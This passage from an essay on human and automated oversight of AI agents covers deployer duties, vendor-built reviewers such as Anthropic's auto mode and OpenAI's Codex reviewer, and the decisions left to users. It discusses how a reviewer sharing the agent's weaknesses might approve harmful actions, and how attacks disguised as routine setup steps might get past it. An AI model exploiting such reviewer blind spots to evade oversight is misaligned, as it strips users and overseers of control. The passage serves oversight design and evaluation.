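- **Make limits easy to set.** Products should explain what each setting does, when to use it and how it changes the agent's behaviour.
- **Show information that suits the person and the task.** An expert doing high-stakes work may need a detailed trace, while a beginner may need an alert and a short summary.

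Deployers should make access to logs and independent assessments a condition of buying an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill. They should name the people who can stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat the work, and count review as part of those people's jobs. They should also check agents at team and organisation level, because one user can't see a fault that appears across several departments.

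These recommendations come from fieldwork with scientists and other research on oversight, and nobody has tested them together. The first may help less than it seems, because better displays in the Microsoft experiments helped people find errors faster but didn't clearly help them find more. Deployers also need some bargaining power to meet the demands placed on them. A bank can insist on audit rights before it buys an agent, but a small business that subscribes online usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

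Still, each duty falls on someone who can carry it out. A developer can see that thousands of users have misunderstood the same button, and an employer can give a reviewer another hour, but a user can't do either, even if she reads her prompts carefully.

### Should the company that sells the agent also check it?

Users who rely on automated review have to trust the developer for both the agent and the model that checks it. The developer also benefits when customers get more done, and Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the agent and the reviewer share a weakness, the reviewer may allow a harmful action that the agent proposes.

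The developer can also overrule the user. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but OpenAI says the reviewer may refuse it again. These limits protect users who approve actions without reading them, but frustrate those who have good reasons to go ahead.

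But users weren't providing the protection this objection assumes. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Users with permission prompts already trust the developer, whose software determines when a prompt appears and what it shows. Someone who approves nearly everything gives up very little human judgement by switching to automated review.

Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking users for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions. He doubts that any version could stop an attack disguised as a normal step in setting up a project. He proposes keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

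The reply is persuasive for routine approvals but, as Anthropic accepts, weaker for careful users. It also does not show that a particular reviewer is good enough. Outsiders could test that if developers let them plant harmful actions in current products and publish the miss rates. OpenAI has made some progress towards this by publishing its reviewer's code and rules.

Users can also avoid relying on one company for every safeguard. A bank can enforce a spending limit and a hosting company can delay deletions, regardless of what safeguards the agent's developer has built.

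### What only the user can decide

An automated reviewer checks an action against the user's requests and a list of known dangers. It can stop an agent from emptying an inbox. But if the traveller hasn't said that she would pay $80 more to avoid a 5 a.m. departure, the reviewer has no basis for blocking a booking on the cheapest flight, even though that flight may be the wrong one for her.

She also has to decide how much risk to accept. A $300 limit may suit one person and alarm another, and testing the agent can't show which of them is right. The same applies to actions that affect her relationships. She may want to tell the organisers herself that she will leave early, even if a message from the agent would be accurate and harmless.

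Finally, the user has to judge whether the result is good enough. Passi and Singh describe agents that complete about 80% of a task, leaving someone to work out whether the unfinished part just needs routine cleanup or shows that the agent misunderstood the task. A reviewer that checks one action at a time isn't designed to make that judgment.

For the Lisbon trip, the traveller could make four decisions. At the start, she would confirm the conference dates, set the budget and limit the agent to archiving email. Before the agent pays, she would check the ticket against the organisers' dates. She would read the message to the organisers before the agent sends it, and look through the archive before she leaves. Software could handle the searches, forms and sorting without asking her. But if she decides at the last minute to stay for the closing dinner, she will have to tell the agent.
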